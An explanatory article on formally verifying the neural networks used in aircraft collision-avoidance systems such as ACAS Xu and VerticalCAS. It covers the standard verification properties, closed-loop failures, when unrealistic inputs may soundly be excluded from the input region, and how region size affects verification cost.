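# Excluding unrealistic inputs before formally verifying aircraft collision-avoidance neural networks

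## What do collision-avoidance networks do, and what does it mean to verify one?

An airborne collision avoidance system tracks the traffic around an aircraft and recommends a manoeuvre to the pilot or autopilot when a collision looks likely within about a minute. Researchers have built versions in which a neural network chooses the manoeuvre, and have used formal verification (mathematical proof by computer) to check such networks over whole ranges of inputs instead of a sample of cases. Those ranges usually include situations that no two aircraft could be in. Excluding these situations before attempting a proof may save computing time and avoid false alarms, but the proof then covers only the remaining situations.

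The ownship is the aircraft that carries the system, and the intruder is the aircraft it must avoid. An advisory is the system's recommendation, which can be a turn, a climb, or "clear of conflict", meaning that no avoidance is needed. A near mid-air collision (NMAC) occurs when two aircraft are closer than 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically at the same time. Analysts count NMACs instead of actual collisions because they can then treat each aircraft as a point. By one estimate, fewer than one NMAC in ten ends in a collision.

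### From TCAS to a table of scores

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which US regulators made compulsory after mid-air collisions above San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos in 1986. Its logic is a large set of hand-written rules, which *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes in simplified form. TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines. If the time to closest approach and the projected miss distance both fall below set thresholds, it calculates the vertical separation that a standard climb and a standard descent would each produce, assuming that the pilot reacts after five seconds, and picks the direction that produces more. It then selects the weakest advisory in that direction that achieves the required separation.

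Simulations suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft carries it, and about 62 when both carry it and respond. But its rules interact, so changing one threshold can shift the collision risk and the alert rate in ways that are hard to predict. As airspace became more crowded, TCAS produced nuisance alerts that engineers struggled to remove.

The US Federal Aviation Administration therefore began supporting a successor, ACAS X, at the start of the 2010s. ACAS X replaces the rules with a table. For each encounter state on a grid of positions and speeds, the table holds one score per advisory, and the system picks the advisory with the best score. Among its variants, ACAS Xa gives vertical advisories to large aircraft, ACAS Xu serves unmanned aircraft and can also advise turns, and ACAS Xr, still in development, is for helicopters. EUROCAE, the European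 standards body, announced a draft standard for ACAS Xr in *Open Consultation for ED-354* (2026).

The scores come from dynamic programming, a way of solving a problem with many successive decisions by starting at the end. The designers first write the encounter as a Markov decision process. This has a set of states, a set of actions (the advisories), a probability of moving from each state to each other state under each action, and a reward for each action in each state. The rewards encode the trade-off that the designers want: a large penalty for a collision state and smaller ones for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give the update for the score $Q(s,a)$ of advisory $a$ in state $s$:

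$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $R$ is the immediate reward, $T$ is the probability that state $s'$ comes next, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes the calculation converge. For ACAS X, the calculation runs backwards from the moment of possible collision. One second before that moment, the program averages the values of the states that might follow each advisory. The best average becomes the value of the earlier state, and the program steps back another second. As a result, when neither a climb nor a descent can still prevent the collision, the best-scoring option is to issue no advisory.

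### Why neural networks came in

Such tables grow exponentially with the number of variables. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, say that dynamic programming produces a horizontal ACAS Xu table of hundreds of gigabytes. Removing grid points where the scores change slowly shrinks the table by a factor of 180, but the remaining 120 million points, with five scores each, still take more than 2 GB. Modern memory holds this easily, but certifying new computer hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive. A representation under 120 MB would run on the older hardware.

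A neural network trained to reproduce the scores needed 2.4 MB. At the grid points, its best advisory differed from the table's in roughly 2% of cases, compared with more than 6% for decision trees of up to 100 MB. The single large network took fifty times as long as a table lookup, so Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 small ones, only one of which runs for any given state. Over 10 million simulated encounters, the final set had an NMAC probability of 1.451 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ for the table, but it reversed its advisories slightly more often.

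Comparing the network with the known table at every grid point is enough only if the system rounds sensor readings to the grid first. Otherwise, the network must also give sensible answers between grid points, because readings rarely fall exactly on one. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) roughly supports relying on the grid-point check, since it treats the network as a compressed copy of a known, discrete function. Simulation also leaves inputs unchecked, since even millions of encounters are a finite sample of a continuous space. Formal verification is meant to cover the inputs that both methods miss.

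### The ACAS Xu networks and their open relatives

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced 45 networks from an early ACAS Xu prototype as a test case, and most of the verification literature uses them. The system has seven inputs. The ranges below follow MathWorks' *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a software tutorial.

| Input | Meaning | Unit | Range or values |
|---|---|---|---|
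| ρ | distance from ownship to intruder | ft | 0 to 60,760 |
| θ | direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | rad | −π to π |
| ψ | heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | rad | −π to π |
| v_own | speed of the ownship | ft/s | 100 to 1,200 |
| v_int | speed of the intruder | ft/s | 0 to 1,200 |
| τ | time until vertical separation is lost | s | 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 |
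| a_prev | previous advisory | – | the five advisories |

The five advisories are clear of conflict (COC), weak left and weak right at 1.5° per second, and strong left and strong right at 3.0° per second. The last two inputs, the previous advisory and τ, select which network runs. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of τ. Each network takes the other five inputs, passes them through six hidden layers with 300 neurons in total, and outputs five scores, one per advisory. Every hidden neuron is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. The scores are costs, so the advisory with the lowest score is chosen, the reverse of the convention in the equation above.

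Because parts of ACAS X are not public, Julian and Kochenderfer wrote two open-source systems that imitate early versions of it. One of these, VerticalCAS, advises climbs and descents. Its state is the intruder's relative altitude (within 8,000 ft either way), the vertical rates of both aircraft (up to 6,000 ft/min up or down), the previous advisory, and τ, the time until horizontal separation is lost (0 to 40 seconds). In ACAS Xu, τ is instead the time until vertical separation is lost. VerticalCAS has nine advisories and nine networks, one for each previous advisory. The 2019 study assumed an intruder in level flight and dropped its vertical rate, so the networks in that study have only three inputs each. They take up 103 KB in place of a 1.22 GB table and pick the table's advisory 94.9% of the time.

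HorizontalCAS advises turns, like ACAS Xu, but with the ownship's speed fixed at 200 ft/s and the intruder's at 185 ft/s. It has 40 networks, each with three inputs.

These are research networks, not the certified product, so a flaw in one is not evidence of a flaw in equipment now flying. Julian and Kochenderfer call their two systems "notional examples", and *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) calls them proof-of-concept implementations. The American standards body RTCA (2020) has published a standard for ACAS Xu, but the 2025 review by Katz and colleagues describes the accepted ACAS X logic as a lookup table and mentions neural compression only as recent research. A guide by EUROCONTROL, the air traffic management organisation, lists TCAS II and ACAS Xa (with its companion Xo, for special procedures such as closely spaced runways)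 as the only systems that operators must use in Europe.

### What a verification query asks

Let $N$ be a network, $R$ a region of inputs and $P$ a condition on the outputs. A verification query asks whether

$$\text{for every } x \in R, \quad P(N(x)) \text{ holds.}$$

A verifier is a program that either proves this or returns a counterexample, meaning an input in $R$ for which the network violates the condition. The region is usually a box, in which each input has its own minimum and maximum. The ranges of the five numerical inputs in the table above define the full input box of an ACAS Xu network.

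Ten properties from the *Reluplex* paper, written φ₁ to φ₁₀, have become the standard test set. Property φ₃ covers an intruder directly ahead and flying towards the ownship, and requires that "clear of conflict" is not the best advisory. Its region is:

- 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800 ft
- −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 rad, so the intruder is within 3.4° of straight ahead
- ψ ≥ 3.10 rad, so its heading is within 2.4° of exactly opposite
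- v_own ≥ 980 ft/s
- v_int ≥ 960 ft/s

Where no upper limit is given, the limit of the full input box applies. The region occupies about one forty-millionth of that box's volume. The property requires at least one of the four turns, even one in an unhelpful direction, to score lower than COC. The verifier searches the region for a counterexample, which is an input at which the COC score is less than or equal to all four others. If it can show that none exists, the property holds. Katz and colleagues ran this search on 42 of the networks and proved the property for all of them. They left out the three networks for which the previous advisory was COC and at least 60 seconds remained before the loss of vertical separation.

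Satisfying φ₃ adds very little safety, because aircraft in this region approach each other at more than 1,900 ft/s and meet in under a second. A strong turn moves the ownship sideways by less than 25 ft in that time, and the two aircraft will pass within 500 ft of each other horizontally whatever the network outputs. Julian and Kochenderfer call properties of this type "only sanity checks". Passing φ₃ is weak evidence that a network is safe, though failing it would be a reason for suspicion.

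The full set, with the results that Katz and colleagues obtained, looks like this:

| Property | Situation | Required output | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ₁ | intruder distant and much slower | COC score at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timeouts |
| φ₂ | same region, previous advisory a turn | COC not the worst | 36 | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples |
| φ₃ | intruder close ahead, approaching | COC not the best | 42 | all proved |
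| φ₄ | intruder close ahead, moving away more slowly | COC not the best | 42 | all proved |
| φ₅ | intruder near, approaching from the left | strong right | 1 | proved |
| φ₆ | intruder at least 12,000 ft away and not ahead | COC | 1 | proved |
| φ₇ | full input box, τ = 100 s | no strong turn | 1 | timeout |
| φ₈ | intruder behind on a similar heading, τ = 100 s, previously weak left | COC or weak left | 1 | counterexample |
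| φ₉ | intruder nearby, previously weak right | strong left | 1 | proved |
| φ₁₀ | intruder at least 36,000 ft away and not ahead | COC | 1 | proved |

Someone still has to interpret a counterexample. The one for φ₈ revealed a real disagreement between the network and the lookup table, which simulations had also shown, and the plan was to retrain the network. But Katz and colleagues judged the 35 counterexamples for φ₂ acceptable, because the networks tend strongly to repeat their previous advisory.

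A timeout means only that the program reached its time limit, and another verifier may still answer the same query. CAISAR is a platform that passes one query to several verifiers. In its tutorial *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, the verifier Marabou timed out after ten minutes on φ₃ for the first of the 45 networks, but nnenum proved the property within the same limit. Some verifiers can also return "unknown".

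A verifier is sound if its definite answers are always right, so "proved" means that no counterexample exists in the region. It is complete if it can settle every query, given unlimited time. Many verifiers give up completeness for speed by computing an over-approximation of the network's outputs, a set that contains every possible output and may contain others. If the whole set satisfies the condition, so does the network. If part of the set violates it, the query remains unresolved, because the network may never produce those outputs.

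The Reluplex procedure is sound and complete in theory. However, the program that Katz and colleagues ran used floating-point arithmetic, and they say that their safeguards against rounding error do not guarantee soundness. Even a sound proof covers only inputs in $R$.

### Why a correct decision is not yet a safe flight

All ten properties are open-loop, meaning they concern a single decision of a single network. In flight, each advisory changes the ownship's path, which changes the inputs to the next decision a second later, when the system may switch to a different network. Closed-loop verification covers the networks and the moving aircraft together over time.

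Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, did such an analysis on the 45 prototype networks. Their assumptions favoured the system: perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory, constant speeds, and an intruder that flies in a straight line. They worked backwards in time from the states that count as an NMAC, looking for any path that began with the aircraft more than 60,760 ft apart, beyond the system's range. They found several. In one, a fast intruder approaches from behind while the ownship is already moving clear of its path, and the networks turn the ownship back into that path, causing a collision that would not have happened without the system.

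Katz and colleagues had tested φ₃ and φ₄ on 42 of these 45 networks and proved both properties for all 42, so this failure could not have been predicted from the open-loop results. Random simulation was also an unreliable way to find it. A batch of 1.5 million random encounters contained about 17 unsafe cases on average when both aircraft were at the same altitude. When τ counted down from some starting value, the average was 0.07, so most batches would have contained none.

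Bak and Tran eventually proved safety for a version of the system that rounds its inputs, but only for ownship speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. Because real aircraft also fly slower than this, the restriction leaves realistic cases unverified, unlike an exclusion that removes only cases that cannot happen.

Open-loop queries are still useful as part of a larger analysis. Julian and Kochenderfer use verifiers to bound what the network can advise in each small cell of the state space, and combine those bounds with the laws of motion to find which states can follow.

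### The trouble with the input box

Each of these proofs starts from a region of inputs, and the easiest region to write down is the input box. Inputs vary independently within the box, so it includes any distance with any speed, and any previous advisory with any current motion, even if no encounter could produce the combination.

The counterexamples to φ₂, for example, lie where the intruder is more than nine nautical miles away and flying at 60 ft/s or less, the ownship is flying at 1,145 ft/s or more, and the previous advisory was a turn. A flight can reach that state only if the system was already advising a turn one second earlier, for a slow and very distant aircraft. If the system never does so, the counterexamples cannot occur. The query doesn't include whether it does, so the verifier searches the whole region and reports impossible violations in the same form as real ones.

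An engineer might discard a large share of a box. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, divided a VerticalCAS box into 192,000 combinations and kept 76,416. However, they removed combinations that they judged could not lead to a conflict, which is a looser test than whether a combination ever occurs.

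Even the stricter test depends on assumptions, such as how quickly the pilot responds. The VerticalCAS box includes a state in which the previous advisory was to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more and the ownship is descending at 6,000 ft/min, the limit of the box. If the pilot obeyed at once, with at least the 8.33 ft/s² of upward acceleration that the VerticalCAS model prescribes, the descent would slow by at least 500 ft/min in one second. The aircraft must then have been descending at 6,500 ft/min or faster when the advisory came, which is outside the box, so the state appears impossible and safe to leave out. But if the pilot takes two seconds to react, the aircraft can be in that state, and a proof that excluded it would not cover the flight.

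## Which inputs count as unrealistic, and when may they be left out?

Whether an engineer may leave out the descending aircraft in that example depends on how two sets of inputs overlap. Let $T$ be the real situations, meaning all inputs that can occur in operation, whether or not anyone has listed them. Let $R$ be the restricted region, the part of the input box that the engineer keeps for verification. A proof over $R$ covers operation if

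$$\text{for every } x \in T:\quad x \in R \quad\text{or}\quad x \text{ is safe whatever the network answers.}$$

The simplest way to meet this condition is for $T$ to lie entirely inside $R$. Otherwise, someone has to show that no advisory can cause harm in any real situation outside $R$.

The verifier does not determine which inputs are unrealistic or when they may be left out. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) presents a result for one ACAS Xu network as a contract: if the input lies within 0.28 of the point (0.19, 0.31, 0.28, 0.33, 0.33), in the network's scaled units, then the advisory is "clear of conflict". The proof establishes this conditional, but not whether flights stay near that point.

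### Why the region may be too large but never too small

In *Verifying an Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Network with Marabou*, Liu, Cofer and Osipychev (2023) checked a network that turns a small aircraft away from an intruder and later back to its planned route. Its eight inputs include the ownship's distance from its starting point, $d_i$, and its distance from the line between the starting point and the destination, $d_v$. Both run from 0 to 1 after scaling, so the input box for this pair is a square. But the starting point lies on the line, so the ownship can never be further from the line than from the starting point. Every physically possible pair therefore lies in the triangle where $d_v \le d_i$, which is half of the square.

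| Region $R$ | Contains all real pairs? | If the verifier finds no counterexample | If it finds one |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole square | yes | the property holds for every real pair | it may be impossible, such as $d_i = 0.2$, $d_v = 0.8$ |
| triangle $d_v \le d_i$ | yes | the property holds for every real pair | it respects the relation |
| narrower triangle $d_v \le 0.5\,d_i$ | no | real pairs such as $d_i = 0.6$, $d_v = 0.5$ remain unchecked | it respects the relation |

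An oversized region takes more computing time to verify and produces false alarms, but an engineer can examine each alarm and dismiss it. If the region is too small, the verifier reports "proved" and its output doesn't show which situations were left out. A combination should therefore stay in if it is unclear whether it can occur. Stefani and colleagues adopt this policy for combinations of uncertain relevance.

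Verification can reveal faults even when the region it checks is too small. The exact relation between the two distances involves the sine of an angle, but the verifier Marabou accepts only linear constraints. Liu and colleagues therefore fixed the angle in each query, which left the angles between their chosen values unchecked. The violations they found still count against the network, but if they had found none, there could still have been violations at the unchecked angles.

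Keeping the full input box is less cautious than it looks, because the box can leave out realistic inputs. The ACAS Xu box only covers intruder speeds up to 1,200 ft/s, and a fighter at Mach 1.5 flies faster than that. MathWorks' *Verify Global Stability of ACAS Xu Neural Networks* nevertheless describes the box as "the space of all valid inputs".

### Six reasons for an exclusion

"Unrealistic" can mean at least six different things, and each calls for its own evidence.

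| Reason | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs contradict one another by definition | the ownship is further from its route than from its starting point on that route | how the software calculates each input, and how large sensor errors can be |
| Aircraft cannot physically do it | a climb rate beyond that of any aircraft in the airspace | performance limits for the ownship and for every possible intruder |
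| The system never reaches the state | the previous advisory was a turn, but the intruder was too distant and slow to cause one | all possible starting situations, limits on motion, and proof of the decisions along the way |
| The network's answer makes no difference | harmless: the altitude gap is too large to close in the time left; hopeless: the aircraft are too close to manoeuvre | harmless: proof of safety under every advisory; hopeless: proof that no flight gets into the state |
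| The situation lies outside the intended operation | a hostile intruder pursues the ownship | a documented limit on operation, and a way to enforce it or to notice when it no longer holds |
| The situation is merely improbable | an intruder turns sharply in the last few seconds | a probability estimate with its uncertainty, and the regulator's agreement to a weaker claim |

Contradictory inputs are the easiest to prove impossible, but the network receives measurements, so $T$ has to include whatever imperfect sensors produce. If the software calculates $d_i$ and $d_v$ from the same position estimate, the relation between them holds even when that estimate is wrong. If they come from separate instruments, errors can push a pair just outside the triangle, so $R$ needs a margin to include it.

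An input the network never receives can also describe a situation that does occur. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, studied a version of VerticalCAS that gives the network a τ of 6 whenever fewer than six seconds remain, to keep it from switching to "clear of conflict" when an NMAC is unavoidable. The network therefore never receives a τ of 3, but encounters with three seconds left still happen. They kept these encounters in the analysis by evaluating the network at τ = 6.

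Studies use different physical limits for vertical rate. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) checked the ACAS X lookup table in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, and one of their problem cases starts with the ownship climbing at 10,000 ft/min. The VerticalCAS input box stops at 6,000 ft/min, Stefani and colleagues stop at 3,200, and the grid on which Julian and Kochenderfer proved VerticalCAS safe stops at 2,500. These limits are modelling choices, and a narrow one excludes real aircraft unless the operator's fleet cannot exceed it. Even then, the narrow limit is justified only for the ownship. The intruder could be any aircraft in the same airspace, so its limits have to be those of the most capable aircraft there.

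### Why reachability is circular

Some inputs are consistent and flyable but never arise, because no sequence of events leads to them. The counterexamples to φ₂ may be of this type, but only if the networks never advise a turn in the states one second earlier. That condition is a claim about the networks' outputs, and the verification was supposed to establish such claims. The problem is general, because a network's advisories help determine which inputs it receives later.

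The argument works if each step relies only on decisions that have already been checked. Julian and Kochenderfer apply their combination of verifier bounds and laws of motion one second at a time, beginning with all states in which an encounter could start. For VerticalCAS, they include all states with τ at its 40-second maximum. At every later step, they also add the states with the largest altitude difference, because an intruder can appear from above or below with less than 40 seconds left. Omitting these states would make $R$ too small.

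Excluding inputs this way doesn't necessarily reduce the work of verifying the network. In the VerticalCAS study, the verifier completed 52.5 million queries, covering every cell of the grid, before the reachability calculation began.

One way to avoid circular reasoning is to assume that the system may give any advisory at any moment. A state that is still unreachable is then unreachable for every network, though fewer states will qualify. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) instead uses an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves once inside, provided the controller obeys stated rules. The proof of the invariant depends only on the rules and the laws of motion. A verifier then checks whether the network obeys the rules at every state in the invariant. If it does, a flight that starts inside the invariant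 stays inside, because each decision leads to states where the check also covers the next decision.

Teuber and colleagues also allow simple limits on the inputs, such as the range on which a network was trained. Their model then discards any flight that goes outside these limits. The resulting theorem is correct but applies only to flights that stay within the limits, and someone has to show separately that real flights do.

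If the developers retrain the network, they have to justify again any exclusion that relied on what the old network would do, but an exclusion that holds under every possible advisory remains valid.

### Harmless and hopeless states

Other situations do occur, but the network cannot change their outcome. Liu and colleagues checked whether a network meant to keep two aircraft 2,000 m apart could let the distance shrink once the aircraft were exactly that far apart. In the geometry they analysed, with both aircraft at the same speed, whether the distance shrinks depends on the intruder's relative heading and on the ownship's turn, which cannot exceed 3° per second either way. Whatever the network outputs, the distance grows if the relative heading is 3° or more and shrinks if it is −3° or less, so they searched only between these values.

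A situation counts as harmless only if it stays safe under every advisory, including bad ones. A bad advisory can endanger aircraft that are currently on safe courses. In one case Jeannin and colleagues found, the ownship climbs at 3,000 ft/min towards an intruder that is 1,200 ft higher, 4,000 ft away and descending at the same rate. Without an advisory, the ownship would pass about 1,000 ft above the intruder. But the ACAS X table advises "do not climb", the ownship levels off, and an NMAC follows about 20 seconds later.

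One of the exclusions by Stefani and colleagues fails this test. They removed all states in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, which they considered non-critical. Suppose that the ownship is 400 ft below an intruder in level flight and descending at 300 ft/min, with 18 seconds until the aircraft are closest. If the network wrongly advises a climb at 1,500 ft/min, and the pilot obeys at once with the 8.33 ft/s² of the VerticalCAS model, the ownship will be within 5 ft of the intruder's altitude by then. A good network would not advise this climb, but excluding these states means that nobody checks whether the network does. Stefani and colleagues were deciding which situations need test scenarios, not writing a proof, but they do say that their reduction discards no safety-relevant combination. Their other constraint, an altitude limit derived from the maximum vertical rate, is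 sounder because it does not depend on the advisory.

No decision can be right in a hopeless state, so checking the network's decision there is pointless. Jeannin and colleagues give the example of two aircraft flying head-on at the same altitude, too close to manoeuvre. The head-on cases in property φ₃ are hopeless if the aircraft have already lost vertical separation, but harmless if they will stay vertically separated for several more seconds.

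If a check omits hopeless states, those in which no advisory is safe, and nobody examines how flights get there, a network could regularly steer aircraft into them and still pass. A safety argument has to rule out both encounters that begin in a hopeless state and decisions that lead into one when a better advisory was available. Julian and colleagues searched VerticalCAS for such decisions, omitting the hopeless states, and found thousands. Even if they had found none, the guarantee would have held only for encounters that begin outside the omitted region. An encounter may begin inside it if the sensors detect the intruder too late.

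Counting hopeless states together with safe ones can also make results look better than they are. Jeannin and colleagues examined about 649 billion points of the ACAS X table and, assuming a three-second pilot delay, classed 97.7% as "safe or unresolvable". Unresolvable points are those where neither the table's advisory nor any alternative was provably safe, so the share of safe points is lower than 97.7%.

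A collision may still be avoidable in many of these "unresolvable" states. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues distinguish "unsafe" states, in which no current action guarantees that the ownship can avoid the intruder, from "fail" states, in which a collision is unavoidable or already happening. In an unsafe state, the worst possible intruder might cause a collision, but a real one may fly straight on, and a good advisory could still help. Dropping unsafe states from the check therefore leaves some important decisions unexamined.

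### Situations the system is not meant to handle, and improbable ones

The operational design domain (ODD) is the documented set of conditions in which developers intend a system to operate and must show that it works. Excluding a situation because it lies outside the ODD makes $T$ itself smaller. This is legitimate if procedures or equipment keep the system within those conditions, or at least detect when it has left them. Merely documenting an assumption, such as that other aircraft will not turn, is not enough.

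Stanley Bak's closed-loop analysis assumed an intruder in straight flight. In Stony Brook University's *Verifying Neural Networks to Avoid Air-to-Air Collisions*, he explains that a faster, hostile intruder may make a collision unavoidable because it can always turn towards the ownship. Julian and Kochenderfer likewise cannot guarantee safety if the intruder manoeuvres as well as the ownship or better. It seems reasonable to exclude deliberate pursuit from the ODD of a civil system, but not every turning intruder, because ordinary traffic turns. Jeannin and colleagues defend their straight-line assumption by pointing out that most aircraft fly straight most of the time, which is an argument from probability.

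Improbable situations still belong to $T$, so leaving them out breaks the containment rule unless they are also harmless. If they are not harmless, verification can show only that the system is safe except in situations whose combined probability is below some bound. Stefani and colleagues allow such exclusions only if the certification authority accepts them. The bound must also be small compared with the system's known remaining risk. The compressed ACAS Xu networks had about 1.5 NMACs per 10,000 simulated encounters. Excluding situations that arise in one encounter in 1,000 would leave 10 encounters per 10,000 unexamined, nearly seven times the number of NMACs.

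Exclusions of this kind can be hidden in the model of the aircraft's motion, even if the input box stays the same. When the advisory is "clear of conflict", the model behind the VerticalCAS table gives the ownship a 25% chance each second of accelerating upwards at 10.7 ft/s², and a 25% chance of accelerating downwards at the same rate. The safety proof by Julian and Kochenderfer allows at most 8 ft/s² in either direction, so it leaves out accelerations that the table's model treats as common. They chose narrower limits because a formal analysis counts every possible near mid-air collision, however unlikely.

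## Why does a smaller input region make verification cheaper, and by how much?

A smaller region usually leaves the verifier fewer cases to check, but how much this reduces the work depends on which inputs are removed. A thin slice of the input box may account for most of the work, so removing most of the box may make almost no difference if that slice remains. Much depends on how many of the network's neurons are on for some inputs in the region and off for others.

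### How undecided neurons multiply the cases

A ReLU neuron is on when its weighted sum is positive; otherwise it is off and outputs zero. If every neuron stays on or stays off throughout a region, the network is a linear function there, and a verifier can calculate its largest and smallest outputs directly. A neuron that is on for some inputs in the region and off for others is undecided, and the verifier may have to examine both cases.

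Suppose a neuron computes $a + b - 0.5$, where $a$ and $b$ each lie between −1 and 1. The sum ranges from −2.5 to 1.5, so the neuron is undecided and the verifier splits the problem in two:

- on: $a + b \ge 0.5$, and the output is $a + b - 0.5$
- off: $a + b \le 0.5$, and the output is 0

Suppose that $b$ never exceeds −0.5 in a real encounter. The sum then ranges from −2.5 to 0, so the neuron outputs zero for every remaining input and the verifier no longer needs to split it into two cases. Keeping only values of $b$ from 0.5 upwards would shrink the region by the same amount, but the sum would range from −1 to 1.5, so the verifier would still need the split.

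With $k$ undecided neurons, there are up to $2^k$ combinations of on and off. If all 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network are undecided, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Most of them cannot occur, because all the neurons depend on the same five inputs, and a verifier can rule out large groups of them at once. Still, restricting the inputs so that ten more neurons are fixed on or off divides the number of cases by up to 1,024.

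No known method avoids this growth for every network. Katz and colleagues proved in the *Reluplex* paper that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, and here a counterexample can be checked by running the network on it. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark for which Edoardo Manino generated 100 random logical formulas with up to 100 true-or-false variables each. He turned each formula into a small ReLU network that has a counterexample exactly when some choice of true and false values satisfies the formula. A verifier that was fast on every such network would therefore be fast on every such formula, and all known algorithms for these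 formulas take exponential time in the worst case. A smaller input region often makes a particular query easier to verify, although it does not change this worst case.

### Bounds, splits and grids

Verifiers avoid most case splits by calculating bounds first. The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which starts with the minimum and maximum of each input and calculates bounds for each neuron, layer by layer. It is fast, but the bounds are often too wide because it doesn't account for neurons sharing inputs.

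*Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) gives a small example in which interval arithmetic overestimates a network's output. The network outputs the larger of two numbers $x$ and $y$, both between 0 and 1. One hidden neuron computes $x$, the other computes $y - x$, and the network adds the two results after applying ReLU to each. The output never exceeds 1, but interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2 because it bounds each neuron separately and each can reach 1. They cannot both reach 1 at once, since the second does so only when $x$ is 0.

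Symbolic bounds are tighter because they express each neuron's limits as a formula in the inputs. Here they lower the bound from 2 to 1.5. If the property requires an output of at most 1, the query is still unresolved, and the verifier has to split the region into smaller pieces and recalculate the bounds for each. This procedure, called branch and bound, continues until the verifier proves every piece safe or finds a counterexample.

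Splitting helps because narrower input ranges give narrower neuron ranges, so more neurons are decided. Splitting each of five input ranges in half produces 32 boxes, each with 1/32 of the original volume. Excluding inputs so that all five ranges are halved therefore has the same effect as making these splits in advance and discarding 31 of the 32 boxes without checking them.

Some studies divide the input region into a fixed grid instead of splitting it only where necessary. With five inputs, ten intervals per input give 100,000 cells, and twenty give 3.2 million. If every cell needs its own query, each excluded cell removes one query, so a 60% reduction like the one Stefani and colleagues made for VerticalCAS would mean 60% fewer queries. Keeping only states where the decision matters can reduce 23.2 million cubes to 185,000.

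### ACAS Xu: from days to seconds

In 2017, the Reluplex program finished some ACAS Xu queries in seconds and others in days, and five queries, including φ₇, timed out.

The yearly competition VNN-COMP now uses these properties as a benchmark. It checks φ₁ to φ₄ on all 45 networks and the other six properties on one network each, for a total of 186 queries. In 2026, each query had a time limit of 116 seconds. The table combines the 2026 results from Ladner and colleagues with the 2025 results from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

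| Verifier | Queries solved in 2025 | Queries solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 186 | 186 |
| Vibecheck | – | 186 |
| PyRAT | 185 | 186 |
| CORA | 183 | 184 |
| NeuralSAT | 186 | 183 |
| nnenum | 186 | 183 |
| NNV | 110 | 177 |

In both years, the verifiers that solved every query proved the property in 139 of them and found a counterexample in 47. Six of the counterexamples are to φ₃ and φ₄, on the three networks that Katz and colleagues left out of their tests of these properties.

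Most of the 2026 queries took α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and the new verifier Vibecheck less than five seconds each. One of the hardest took 12.9, 13.1 and 18.1 seconds respectively. These times exclude startup, which took 1.7 to 7.5 seconds, often longer than the proof itself. All three found a counterexample to φ₇ in under two seconds.

Part of the speed comes from running on a computer with a graphics processor. But nnenum solved all 186 queries in 2025 on ordinary processors, so much of the improvement since 2017 must come from better algorithms.

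Excluding inputs saves little computing time on a single query for a network this small. The savings become important when a study involves millions of queries. At one second each, the 52.5 million queries in the VerticalCAS study would take a single computer more than 600 days. Larger networks are also still difficult to verify. When Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 queries about image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, 2,994 timed out.

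### Why time does not follow volume

The 2026 run times for PyRAT show how loosely the size of a region and the cost of a query are connected:

| Query | Share of the full input box | Answer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ₃ on 42 networks | 1/40,000,000 | proved | 0.8 to 3.3 s |
| φ₁ on 45 networks | about 1/5,000 | proved | 1.1 to 2.8 s |
| φ₂ on one network | about 1/5,000 | proved | 13.1 s |
| φ₇ on one network | the whole box | counterexample | 1.8 s |

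The region of φ₁ is about 8,000 times as large as that of φ₃, but the typical verification time was only about 1.5 seconds instead of 1.1. This comparison is rough because the two properties also place different conditions on the output. Properties φ₁ and φ₂ share the same region and differ only in the output condition. On the network where φ₂ took 13.1 seconds, PyRAT proved φ₁ in 1.5 seconds, so the output condition alone caused the ninefold difference.

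The savings aren't always proportional to the size of the excluded region, partly because a verifier can often verify a large, easy part of the input region in a few steps. Suppose that 90% of a region takes 10 boxes to verify and the remaining 10% takes 990. Excluding the easy 90% saves 1% of the boxes, while excluding the difficult 10% saves 99%.

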